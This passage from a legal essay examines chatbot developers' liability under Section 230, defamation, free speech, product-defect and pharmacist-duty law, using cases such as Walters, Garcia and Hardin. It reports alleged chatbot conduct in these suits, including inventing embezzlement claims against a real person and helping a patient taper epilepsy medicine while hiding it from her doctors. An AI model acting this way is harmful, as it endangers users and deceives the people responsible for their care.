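A minority disagrees, including the law firm Crowell & Moring, which argues in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* that Section 230's protection can extend to generative AI. It draws on a 2023 decision in which the Supreme Court treated Twitter's recommendation algorithm as a passive channel that handled all content alike. But that algorithm passed on posts that users had written, whereas a chatbot composes its answers. The privacy lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune (2025) that he expected courts to extend Section 230 as far as they could.

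The first rulings of 2026 went mostly the other way. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said they had lost money to a share scam advertised on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's advertising tool had allegedly generated some of the false text and images from the scammers' prompts. In March a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, writing that the scammers had supplied the inspiration but the language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day, he applied Section 230 to a similar scam in *Suddeth v. Meta* because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. The post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 protects a model that repeats someone else's text word for word,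 but not one that produces something new.

The *Bouck* judge also held that the investors could sue for negligence without pleading a special relationship, because they alleged that Meta had done more than fail to act. This resembles Cardozo's distinction between launching a harm and withholding a benefit, and it would help a patient whom a chatbot had told that two drugs were safe together. But the investors lost in June, even though they had got past Section 230. The judge reasoned that if Meta had helped write the false statements, the case was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred the investors from bringing it under state law.

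Section 230 may now protect companies less even where it applies. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the statute is a defence to liability and does not make a company immune from being sued. Mike Masnick criticized the decision on the technology blog Techdirt because he thinks the statute's main value was in ending bad cases as early as possible.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The developer won the first American judgment on a chatbot's false statement about a real person. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarized the parts of the complaint he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the whole document, it responded that it could not open links, but after he tried several times it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, a radio host,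 of embezzling its money. The real lawsuit did not mention Walters. Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and he never published it.

Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* sets out the court's three grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because OpenAI had repeatedly warned users about errors and ChatGPT had told him it could not read the document. Second, Walters had not shown fault. He had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, while OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company led the industry in reducing errors. Walters argued that it was careless to release a system known to invent things, but the judge thought this would make OpenAI liable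 for every mistake, however careful it had been. Third, Walters admitted he had suffered no harm.

*Walters* gives the publisher view less support than it seems to. The judge compared OpenAI with a reasonable publisher, but defamation law already requires publishers to take care, so Walters lost for lack of proof that OpenAI had been careless. Under *Winter*, a court would never consider how carefully OpenAI had tested its model, whereas a patient suing under the *Walters* approach could at least try to prove carelessness.

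The court's treatment of warnings may matter more. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) welcomes the result because it rewards companies both for warning users and for reducing errors. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that if such disclaimers are always enough, there will be no more such cases, and that a company as large as OpenAI practically sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it. Browning objects that readers know newspapers make mistakes too, and that this has never excused a newspaper from libel. His objection seems right for general disclaimers, because a patient who has read only that "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information" does not know which sentence to doubt. Riehl had much more reason for doubt, since he knew about the real lawsuit and ChatGPT had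 told him it could not open the file.

A second court has declined to extend *Walters*. The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots invented sexual assault accusations and a criminal record for him. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, refused to dismiss his case. Google relied on its disclaimers, but Adams replied that the Georgia court had ruled after seeing evidence of what Riehl knew and which warnings he had received, and that she had no such evidence. Starbuck also says he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the 22 statements he is suing over appeared. If he can prove that, Google will find it harder to say it could not have known. His victory is only preliminary, because a claim survives this stage in Delaware if it could possibly succeed. Google did not invoke Section 230 in its motion, and it assumed for the sake of argument that a chatbot's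 output can be defamatory.

### Free speech without a speaker

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* that the free-speech reasons for protecting publishers also apply to chatbots. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, but other people's rights are at stake. Part of the protection comes from the rights of the people who create the program, and the larger part from those of its users, who have a right to receive information and to use it in their own speech. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, similarly thinks that restrictions on AI can raise serious constitutional issues when they affect human speakers or listeners. If the government banned chatbots from criticizing its policies, for example, readers would lose access to that criticism.

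Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, reply that the First Amendment protects speech only when the speaker knows what he is saying as he says it. They argue that OpenAI doesn't know what ChatGPT is telling a patient about verapamil, whereas a newspaper's editor knows what the paper prints. Protecting ChatGPT's answer would, for the first time, protect speech "that a speaker does not know he has said". Moses (2026), in *Why I'm Uncertain About 'Speech Certainty'*, prefers a simpler test that would deny protection to the output at the moment of generation because it is not human. He says the Supreme Court has never protected non-human speech without some connection to a user or receiver.

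Austin and Levy respond well to a developer that claims the output as its own speech, but their response to the argument from listeners is weaker, because a reader can learn from a text that nobody has read before. Moses's exception for receivers may also restore most of the protection, since a chatbot normally writes for someone waiting to read the answer. The chilling effect could also be worse because a developer doesn't know what its chatbot will say. An author who fears a lawsuit can delete one doubtful sentence, but a developer that cannot predict the sentence may block the whole subject.

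The argument from listeners' rights is harder to make when the listener is the one suing, because a right to receive information is a strange reason to deny her compensation for a false answer. As with encyclopedias, the argument has to rest on the good answers that other people would lose if such suits succeeded. How many they would lose is a factual question that can't be answered from constitutional principle.

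Courts have only begun to address this. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early case over a teenager's death, was not ready to accept that a chatbot's output is speech, a position that TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls contrary to law and logic. Even if the output is speech, developers would not automatically get the protection Putnam got. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thinks the Constitution probably protects AI output but that defamation law still applies to it. *Daniel* barred liability for careless errors in news, a narrower category than everything a chatbot writes. The judge in *Rosenberg* did not decide the constitutional question and treated free speech as one consideration to weigh against the others.

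## The case for treating the chatbot as a product

Supporters of the product view argue that a developer builds a system and puts it on the market, so a court should begin by asking whether the developer designed it safely, as it would ask about a car's brakes. They think it is a mistake to begin with whether the developer resembles a publisher or a doctor. The main obstacle in American law is the rule in *Winter*, the mushroom case, that ideas and expression are not products. But several courts had already treated printed aeronautical charts as products, and the argument for chatbots begins with those cases.

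### The aeronautical charts

Jeppesen & Co. turned the US government's written landing procedures into drawings and sold them as charts that guide pilots to an airport in bad weather. *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981) followed a crash near Las Vegas. The words and figures on the chart were correct, but its two drawings of the approach, one from above and one from the side, seemed to share a scale although one covered 15 miles and the other three. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the chart was defective, because Jeppesen's contribution to the government's data was a picture that pilots could grasp instantly.

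In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), a chart wrongly showed a West Virginia airport as having a full instrument landing system. Jeppesen argued that it provided a service. The Second Circuit said that an architect's plans, or similar data supplied under "individually-tailored service arrangements", might not be a product, but that a company that mass-produces charts must pay for accidents caused by defects in them.

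The Ninth Circuit went further in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), a case about a plane that hit a mountain near Cold Bay, Alaska, killing its crew of six. The court held Jeppesen liable even though it had accurately drawn the government's faulty procedure. As *Exploitation of Intellectual Property by Electronic Chartmakers* points out, a chartmaker can no longer rely on having copied the government's information correctly.

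The California Court of Appeal took the same approach in *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (1985). On a snowy night in December 1972, a private jet flying at about 2,140 feet struck Johnson Hill, near Adirondack Airport in New York, killing everyone aboard. The hill is 2,257 feet high and was missing from Jeppesen's chart, which instead showed a neighbouring hill of 1,991 feet, low enough for the jet to clear. Jeppesen's own manual instructed staff to show the highest point when a chart had no room for every high point.

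The jury found that Jeppesen had not been negligent and put all the blame on the crew, who had descended below the legal minimum altitude. The appeal court reversed the judgment because the trial judge had refused to let the jury consider strict liability, which he thought applied only to physically dangerous things such as explosives. Justice Gates wrote that courts should decide what counts as a product by the purposes of strict liability, such as spreading the cost of accidents, and not by the dictionary. He also held that a manufacturer must foresee some misuse, so the crew's descent might reduce what Jeppesen owed without ending the claim.

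In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit explained why an aeronautical chart is a product and a mushroom guide is not by comparing the chart to a compass and the guide to a book on how to use one. This isn't entirely convincing, since the foragers used their guide much as a pilot uses a chart, to look up a physical fact and act on it at once. A better reason may be that chartmaking leaves little room for opinion. Jeppesen wrote its manual to minimize its compilers' discretion, whereas someone writing a mushroom guide chooses what to describe and how.

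The court then suggested in an aside that "computer software that fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might also count as a product, like the compass. Much of the product view now rests on this remark. It did not affect the outcome, so it is not binding, but a California court later let a patient pursue a product liability claim over a pharmacy's software in *Hardin v. PDX* (2014).

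Like Jeppesen's charts, chatbots are mass-produced, but on a far larger scale, since developers sell the same model to millions of people. Unlike the charts, each answer is tailored to one person, and the Second Circuit suggested in *Saloomey* that tailored data might fall outside product law. The court probably had in mind an architect working for one client. A chatbot, by contrast, tailors its answers automatically, and its developer can spread the cost of accidents across all its customers, as Jeppesen could.

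### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In May 2025, a federal court in Florida issued the first important ruling on chatbots as products. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, used Character.AI, an app for talking with AI-generated characters, and grew attached to one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide less than a year after he started using the app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google.

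Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts that Character Technologies asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case, partly because its app was software and not a tangible good. She refused. According to Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (2026), she contrasted two earlier decisions. One treated the Lyft app as a product after a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff. The other held that the video game *Mortal Kombat* was not a product when a mother blamed its violent ideas for her son's stabbing. Conway concluded that Character.AI was a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not as far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it.

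Garcia alleged defects including characters programmed with human mannerisms, no age checks, and no way to exclude indecent content or report problems, according to Edwards, Saxon and Harmon's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025). The judge accepted that the conversations themselves may have harmed Sewell, but she reasoned that the alleged design defects had made them possible. She also let the claim against Google proceed, on the theory that it had supplied a component.

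The judge's refusal to treat the output as speech was narrower than some accounts suggest. She held that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and declined to rule for them "at this stage", so they could have tried again with a fuller argument. In July 2025 she refused to certify the ruling for an early appeal, and in January 2026 the parties announced a settlement on largely undisclosed terms. No appeal court reviewed her distinction, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

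*Garcia* is of only limited help to a patient who was given a wrong answer about a drug. A court can decide whether an app should check ages without examining anything a character said, but the patient's complaint begins with a false sentence about Paxlovid and verapamil. To follow *Garcia*, she would have to identify a feature of the system that produced the sentence, such as its reliance on training data instead of a current drug database.

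### The cases against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* include strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains their argument that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the parents also allege OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If they can prove that, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that a safer design was impracticable.

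*Raine* has not gone to trial. In February 2026 a judge grouped it with eleven other California cases under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a name that does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product. He paused the cases until a trial judge was assigned, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

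The other reported rulings have not settled that either. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate wrongful-death suit because the state cases would not resolve all its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The same week, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended as an emergency measure.

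A first ruling for the families might also mean less than it appears. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), Judge McLaughlin of a California trial court let a strict liability claim over Uber's app continue only because the complaint alleged that the app was a product. At that stage a judge must assume the facts the plaintiff alleges are true, and such rulings set no precedent.

Plaintiffs can also challenge a design without proving that it is part of a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should go further and treat such features as products. But the verdict suggests that negligence law can already achieve much of what supporters of the product view want.

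Most of these cases concern suicide, delusion or violence. The case closest to a wrong answer about a drug is a suit that the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, filed in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Colliander (2026), in *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*, adds that ChatGPT allegedly helped her hide the tapering from her doctors, and that the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy. Her parents also accuse ChatGPT of practising medicine without a licence, so their suit treats it as both a product and an adviser.

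### Two tests for a defective design

*Fluor* sets out California's two tests for a defective design, which come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). A plaintiff can win under either. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The jury considers how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what cost and disadvantages that design would have had.

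Suppose a chatbot tells the patient that Paxlovid and verapamil have no known interaction. An ordinary user would probably expect better, since the danger is on Paxlovid's official label. The developer would reply that ordinary users know chatbots make mistakes because the developer tells them so. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, answers this with an imaginary car company that announces that its brakes sometimes fail and asks drivers not to rely on them. Nobody would think the notice made the car safe. He also cites a study in which models from 2025 included a warning in fewer than 1% of their answers to medical questions.

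The brake comparison is a little unfair to developers, because working brakes are an established technology and a model that never errs is not. Users' expectations of chatbots are also still changing. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's highest court restricted the consumer-expectations test to cases where people know from everyday experience what minimum safety to expect. A chatbot's flat denial of a well-known danger might qualify, but a slightly wrong dose of verapamil for someone with weak kidneys probably would not, since most users don't know how well a language model should handle that question.

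The risk-benefit test suits such cases better. The patient could propose that the chatbot look up every pair of drugs in a maintained database before answering. The check would cost money and slow some answers. It could also produce needless warnings that scare patients off Paxlovid.

To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose that in a million conversations about drug pairs, a chatbot wrongly approves 200 dangerous combinations. A database check would catch 180 of them but add 5,000 needless warnings. If one in 20 of those 180 errors would have led to a serious injury, the check prevents nine injuries. If one in 1,000 needless warnings leads to a serious injury, the check also causes five. The design without the check then looks defective, provided the check is affordable. But if one in 500 needless warnings leads to a serious injury, the check causes ten, and leaving it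 out was safer.

The developer is much more likely than the patient to have the real numbers. This matters less in California, where the developer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks once the patient offers enough evidence that the design caused her injury. Many other states expect the patient to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and she might need the developer's test results to do so.

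She would still have to prove causation under either test. If the database also lacked the interaction, the missing check did not injure her. If she ignored an instruction to ask a pharmacist, *Fluor* suggests that a jury could reduce her compensation, as it could for a crew that flew too low.

### The European directive

The European Union has settled by legislation an issue that Judge Conway had to reason out from older cases. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 treats software, including AI systems and programs used over the internet, as a product under strict liability, and the developer as its manufacturer. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Products already on the market by then remain under the 1985 directive, the one in the horseradish case, although a substantial modification can make an old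 product count as a new one.

A product is defective under the new directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can be expected to use the product and any ability it has to keep learning after release. Compensation covers death, bodily injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as money lost by following a chatbot's share tip.

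The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes this defence. The defence would be hard to use for false answers, since developers themselves warn of them.

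But the directive's preamble excludes information, such as the contents of media files and e-books and the bare source code of software. A developer will therefore argue that its software ran as it should and that the patient was hurt by believing a sentence, as was the newspaper reader who put horseradish on her ankle.

The comparison with an e-book is weak, because an e-book's text is complete before anyone opens it and the reading software only displays it, whereas a chatbot's software composes the answer itself. The preamble also recognises that software can cause damage through its execution, and it counts the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as a component of that system. If false data can make a navigation system defective, an injury cannot be excluded merely because it came through information.

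Whether a wrong answer is defective software or mere information seems to depend on where the error came from. If the chatbot displays an incorrect drug leaflet word for word, the information is at fault, not the software. If the leaflet is correct but the chatbot leaves out the warning when summarizing it, the software is at fault. A harder case is a model that absorbed a false claim from many websites during training and repeats it in its own words. The developer seems closer to the maker of a defective product than to a newspaper that printed a herbalist's mistake because, although the falsehood came from others, the developer chose the training data and let the model answer without checking. European courts might still disagree, because the directive does not mention this case.

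American chart law is stricter on copied errors. Jeppesen was liable in *Brocklesby* even though it had reproduced the government's procedure accurately, so a developer there might be liable for the faulty leaflet too.

### Is every wrong answer a design defect?

Critics of the product view can object that it erases the distinction between content and design on which it relies. A better design would have prevented almost any false answer, so a lawyer can turn any complaint about content into one about design by adding that the developer should have filtered the answer. The same argument would have worked against Putnam, whose process for publishing its encyclopedia included no fact-checker. According to Rinkerman, the complaint over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University lists false outputs that appear authoritative among ChatGPT's inherent hazards. If that is enough for liability,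 a developer is liable for everything its model gets wrong, which is what the Georgia judge feared in *Walters*.

The objection succeeds against the consumer-expectations test, at least in its loose form, because nobody expects a false answer about a dangerous drug, so every such answer disappoints an ordinary user. It would also succeed if courts treated wrong answers as manufacturing defects. A product has a manufacturing defect when it differs from what the maker intended, as a cracked bottle does, and the plaintiff does not have to show that a better design was possible. But the model that gave the wrong answer is the same one that gives everyone else the right answer. The randomness in its wording is part of the design, so an occasional bad answer does not depart from what the maker intended to build.

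The risk-benefit test is much less vulnerable, because an error alone does not prove a defect. The patient has to point to a different design that would have done less harm overall. They could show this with evidence from many conversations that the model often misses a particular interaction and that an affordable check would catch it without causing worse errors. A developer that had already adopted the best available check would not be liable for the mistakes that remained. The test is close to negligence in that respect, though in California the developer has to prove its case and being careful is not a defence.

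Courts applying this test must still judge some content. A jury deciding whether a database check improves a chatbot has to know which answers about drugs are true. That is manageable for Paxlovid and verapamil, because the label gives the answer. It would be much more troubling for a disputed diet like the one in *Smith v. Linn*, or for a political question, because a court that ordered a "safer" design would in effect be choosing which opinions the chatbot could express.

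The product view works best where people use a chatbot like a chart, to get a checkable fact that someone will act on. Conway's distinction between the app and the ideas within it does not quite capture this, because the same model states drug interactions and discusses how to live. A court would have to consider what the user was asking for, and then it could not ignore the relationship between the user and the company that answers, which the product view was meant to leave aside.

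## The case for a pharmacist's duties

Supporters of the pharmacist view start from the chatbot's relationship with the user, which the product view leaves aside. Pharmacists give standard information about drugs, much as a reference book does, but they also keep a record of each customer's medicines and allergies. American courts have increasingly made pharmacists' duties depend on what they know about the customer. If courts treated chatbots the same way, a developer would owe little to someone who asks what verapamil is for, and more to someone who asks about Paxlovid after mentioning that they take verapamil.

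### Four duties

In January 1979 a doctor prescribed Cafergot suppositories for Patricia Riff's migraine and told her to use one every four hours. He gave no maximum, although the limit was two per headache in the reference books that Pennsylvania required pharmacists to keep. Morgan Pharmacy copied his instruction onto the label. Riff used at least 15 during one long headache that spring and more in August, when the drug permanently damaged the nerves and circulation in her foot.

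In *Riff v. Morgan Pharmacy* (1986), the pharmacy argued that its job was to supply the medicine and that Riff, the patient, had relied only on her doctor. Judge Kelly of the Pennsylvania Superior Court answered that a pharmacist is not a shipping clerk who must obey a doctor's orders without question. Experts had testified that a reasonable pharmacist who saw that a prescription omitted the limit on use would either make sure the patient knew the limit or call the doctor. The court upheld the jury's verdict, which blamed the pharmacy more than the doctor.

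Any competent pharmacist could have seen the error in Riff's prescription without knowing anything about her, but the prescription in *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002) was dangerous only because of the customer's allergies. Heidi Happel had been to a Wal-Mart pharmacy in Illinois about six times, and each time the staff asked about allergies and she listed aspirin, ibuprofen and acetaminophen. Her doctor then prescribed Toradol, a painkiller that people allergic to aspirin must not take. He knew about her allergies but not that they ruled out Toradol. The pharmacy filled the prescription with no warning on the bottle, and she went into anaphylactic shock.

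The Illinois Supreme Court weighed four factors to decide whether Wal-Mart owed the customer a warning. The harm was foreseeable and likely, because the pharmacy knew about both the allergy and the drug. The burden was small, since the pharmacist needed only to telephone the doctor or tell the customer. On the fourth factor, the consequences of imposing a duty, Wal-Mart argued that pharmacies would stop asking about allergies to avoid liability. The court replied that a pharmacy has no reason to ask except to protect the customer, so asking leads her to rely on the pharmacy to act on her answer. It recognised a narrow duty to warn either the doctor or the patient, and sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether Wal-Mart had breached that duty.

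Patrick McLaughlin, who had hurt his back at work, was addicted to a prescription painkiller. During about two months of 1988, pharmacists at a Hooks drugstore refilled his prescriptions 24 times, giving him enough tablets for 188 days. He later came close to suicide, and he and his wife sued. In *Hooks SuperX, Inc. v. McLaughlin* (1994), the Indiana Supreme Court held that when a customer is using up a dangerous drug unreasonably fast, a pharmacist must stop refilling it until the doctor gives explicit directions.

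The store's computer showed McLaughlin's history at every visit, so Hooks already had the information it needed to comply. The court also allowed for innocent explanations, such as recent surgery or an upcoming trip, and said that customers remain responsible for their own safety.

Robert Cottam sued CVS over an incomplete warning about trazodone, an antidepressant. He said that a CVS pharmacist gave him a short form listing possible side effects. The form did not mention priapism, an erection that does not subside and needs urgent treatment, but the longer form that CVS policy required for new prescriptions did. Cottam developed priapism, waited about thirty hours before seeing a doctor, and became permanently impotent. A jury put 51% of the fault on CVS and 49% on Cottam, who received $357,000.

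In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the award even though it held that pharmacies have no general duty to warn about side effects. A customer could reasonably have taken the form for a complete list, so CVS owed him a duty "commensurate with what it appeared to have undertaken". A single sticker about drowsiness would not have created the same duty, because nobody would take it for a complete list. The court thought advertising could also create a duty, and cited a Michigan case in which a pharmacy had promised that its computer would detect harmful interactions.

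### Counselling as a legal requirement

Congress had meanwhile made talking with patients a routine part of the job. The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 (OBRA '90) required states to make pharmacists review prescriptions for problems such as interactions, and offer to counsel patients about their medicines, under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Congress was responding to findings that 30% to 50% of prescriptions failed to work as intended because people used them improperly. Most states extended the requirement to all patients.

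Indiana's version requires the pharmacist to start the conversation by offering advice on matters such as side effects and interactions, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court reverses summary judgment for pharmacist, CVS*. The appeals court let a couple sue CVS over OsmoPrep, a bowel-cleansing drug, because the pharmacist knew the patient's age and prescription history. It treated this information much as the *Hooks* court had treated the record of fast refills.

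An extract in Case Clips (2011), a digest of Indiana decisions, adds that the state's statutes and regulations describe part of a pharmacist's duty but do not create it by themselves. That helps the case for extending the duty to chatbots, which no pharmacy regulation covers, because a duty that came only from the regulations would apply only to pharmacists.

### Why many states recognise no general duty to warn

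Many courts still hold that a pharmacist who fills a prescription correctly need not warn the customer about the drug's ordinary risks. In *Morgan v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (2000), a Texas jury found Wal-Mart negligent for not warning a family about desipramine, an antidepressant that the parents blamed for their son's death. The appeals court reversed the verdict because Wal-Mart had no special knowledge of the son's medical history. The law firm Reed Smith's fifty-state survey, *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All*, lists Alabama among the states whose highest courts have repeatedly protected pharmacists.

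These courts usually extend the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug maker satisfies its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the prescribing doctor. The doctor knows the patient's history and has weighed the drug's risks against its benefits, so a pharmacist who adds a list of dangers may undermine the decision to prescribe it. The Texas court worried that cautious pharmacies would warn of everything and frighten patients out of taking medicine they needed. GPT-5's unnecessary alerts about intensive-care patients suggest that a duty on chatbots could have the same effect. *Cottam* also cites a Pennsylvania decision that distinguished pharmacists from other shopkeepers because pharmacists don't choose which drugs to offer and their customers don't choose which to buy.

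States now disagree mostly about dangers specific to one patient. Steven Jensen had taken oxycodone, an opioid, for years when his doctor added clonazepam, a sedative. The Food and Drug Administration requires its strongest warning about taking the two together. The Walgreens pharmacist overrode an on-screen alert, and Jensen died within 36 hours. In October 2025 the Utah Supreme Court held in *Jensen v. Walgreen Co* that the learned intermediary doctrine excuses pharmacists only from warning about a drug's general risks. Pharmacists who know of a risk specific to the patient, or see an obvious error in the prescription, must act as a reasonably prudent pharmacist would. The court found that most states that had considered the question had limited the doctrine in negligence cases.

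Courts differ on the limits of a pharmacist's duty to warn. National Law Review's *Learned Intermediary Doctrine Protects Pharmacy from Liability for Failure to Warn* describes a later Illinois decision that refused to apply *Happel* where a doctor had prescribed a drug for too long, because the pharmacist had only followed the doctor's orders. The American Pharmacists Association's *Court rules that pharmacy information sheets fulfill duty to warn* reports on a court that accepted an exception for specific known dangers but held that the drug interaction in that case did not qualify.

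The choice of rule could decide the Paxlovid example. *Happel* concerned a contraindication, which the court understood as a situation where a patient must never take the drug. Paxlovid's label leaves its use with verapamil to medical judgment, so a pharmacist in Illinois might owe no warning. In Utah, a jury could ask whether a prudent pharmacist would have mentioned the interaction or called the doctor, and a prudent pharmacist probably would have.

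Utah's rule seems better suited to chatbots, because many serious drug interactions, including this one, depend on the dose and the patient. It also lets a court consider whether a warning would have been proportionate, though developers would find it harder to predict than a list of forbidden combinations.

Even if a pharmacist clearly had a duty to warn, the plaintiff may fail to prove that a warning would have prevented the harm. Jensen's doctor testified that if the pharmacist had called, he would have told her to fill the prescription as written. Yeary (2025), on a blog for lawyers who defend drug makers, asks whether such testimony should defeat a claim against a pharmacy, as it can against a manufacturer. The Utah court left causation for trial. Warning Jensen directly might have worked even if calling the doctor would not, since Jensen's wife testified that she and Jensen regularly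 discussed his medicines and that he would have told her about a warning.

### One leaflet and the companies behind it

Pharmacies commonly hand over a printed leaflet with each prescription, and several companies may have helped produce it. California's courts have considered what some of those companies owe the patient.

Bruce Rivera died by suicide at 50, soon after starting the antidepressant Paxil. His family sued First DataBank, which had written the leaflet they said Costco was supposed to give him, alleging that it had buried the suicide warnings in fine print. The California Court of Appeal held in *Rivera v. First Databank, Inc* (2010) that First DataBank owed him no duty. The company had neither made nor sold the drug, and no law required it to publish a leaflet. The leaflet began with a statement that it was only a summary, and it included an instruction to read the manufacturer's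 guide. The family also had no evidence that anything in the leaflet was false, and the official boxed warning they wanted concerned only children and adolescents at the time.

Four years later, the same court allowed a claim against PDX, whose software Safeway's pharmacies used to print a leaflet on lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug. Wolters Kluwer Health had written all eight sections of the leaflet. PDX's software had once offered a five-section version too, but PDX removed that option in 2005 in response to regulatory guidelines. Safeway wanted the short version back, and PDX reprogrammed the software only after Safeway had agreed to cover PDX's legal liability.

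The short version left out a warning that lamotrigine can cause serious and sometimes fatal rashes. Kathleen Hardin read it, took the drug, and suffered a severe skin reaction that blinded and scarred her. She said she would have refused the drug if she had seen the warning. The trial judge followed *Rivera* and dismissed her claim against Wolters Kluwer, the publisher. But the California Court of Appeal allowed her claim against the software company to proceed in *Hardin v. PDX, Inc* (2014).

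The court relied on the undertaking theory. Under section 324A of the Restatement, a company that provides a service to one party may owe reasonable care to a third person if it should recognise that the service is necessary for that person's protection. The third person must then show that the company's carelessness increased the risk of physical harm, that the company had taken over a duty the first party owed him, or that he was hurt because someone relied on the service. PDX worked for Safeway, but the leaflets protected Safeway's patients. PDX had acknowledged in its agreement with Safeway that the full version would better help patients avoid harm.

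This theory could help the elderly father whose daughter asks a chatbot about his medicines. He has no contract with the developer, but Hardin had no contract with PDX either. He would still have to show that the developer had undertaken a service to protect people like him.

PDX pointed out that even the short leaflet carried a notice that it did not cover every side effect and that patients should consult their doctors. The court answered that this notice was relevant to whether PDX had taken enough care, not to whether it owed a duty of care. That duty depended on the nature of PDX's service, so a judge could not dismiss the case merely because of the notice, though a jury could consider how patients would have understood it. On this reasoning, a developer could not avoid a duty by printing "ChatGPT can make mistakes" under every answer.

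Other courts have given such notices more weight. In *Rivera*, the court mentioned a similar notice when explaining why First DataBank owed no duty. Under *Cottam*, a pharmacy's duty depends on what the customer reasonably thinks it has undertaken, so a clear statement that a list is incomplete could reduce the duty itself. A specific notice, such as a statement that the chatbot has not checked for interactions, would therefore protect a developer better than a general warning that it can make mistakes.

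Boranian, who represents drug manufacturers, thinks the court got *Hardin* wrong. He compares PDX to a maker of correction fluid sued over a sentence missing from a letter. The comparison is weak, because PDX knew which sections it was helping to remove and had recently stopped offering the version without them. He also argues that every drug has risks, so anyone who passes on information about drugs can foresee harm, and the theory creates "a duty with no end". This argument has more force for chatbots, which answer questions about almost every drug.

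*Software Manufacturer Denied Section 230 Immunity*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, expresses doubt that many patients read these leaflets. If few do, most patients would find it hard to prove that a longer leaflet would have changed their minds. That problem is smaller with a chatbot, because the patient asked the question and is waiting for the answer.

A chatbot that summarizes a drug label for a patient composes text for the public, as Wolters Kluwer did, and decides which warnings to leave out, as PDX did. A developer that instructs its model to keep answers short, knowing that short answers tend to drop serious warnings, would be in a position close to PDX's. But the court in *Hardin* decided only that the claim had at least minimal merit, and it noted that no California court appeared to have applied the theory to medication warnings before.

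### Sam Nelson and the proposal for chatbots

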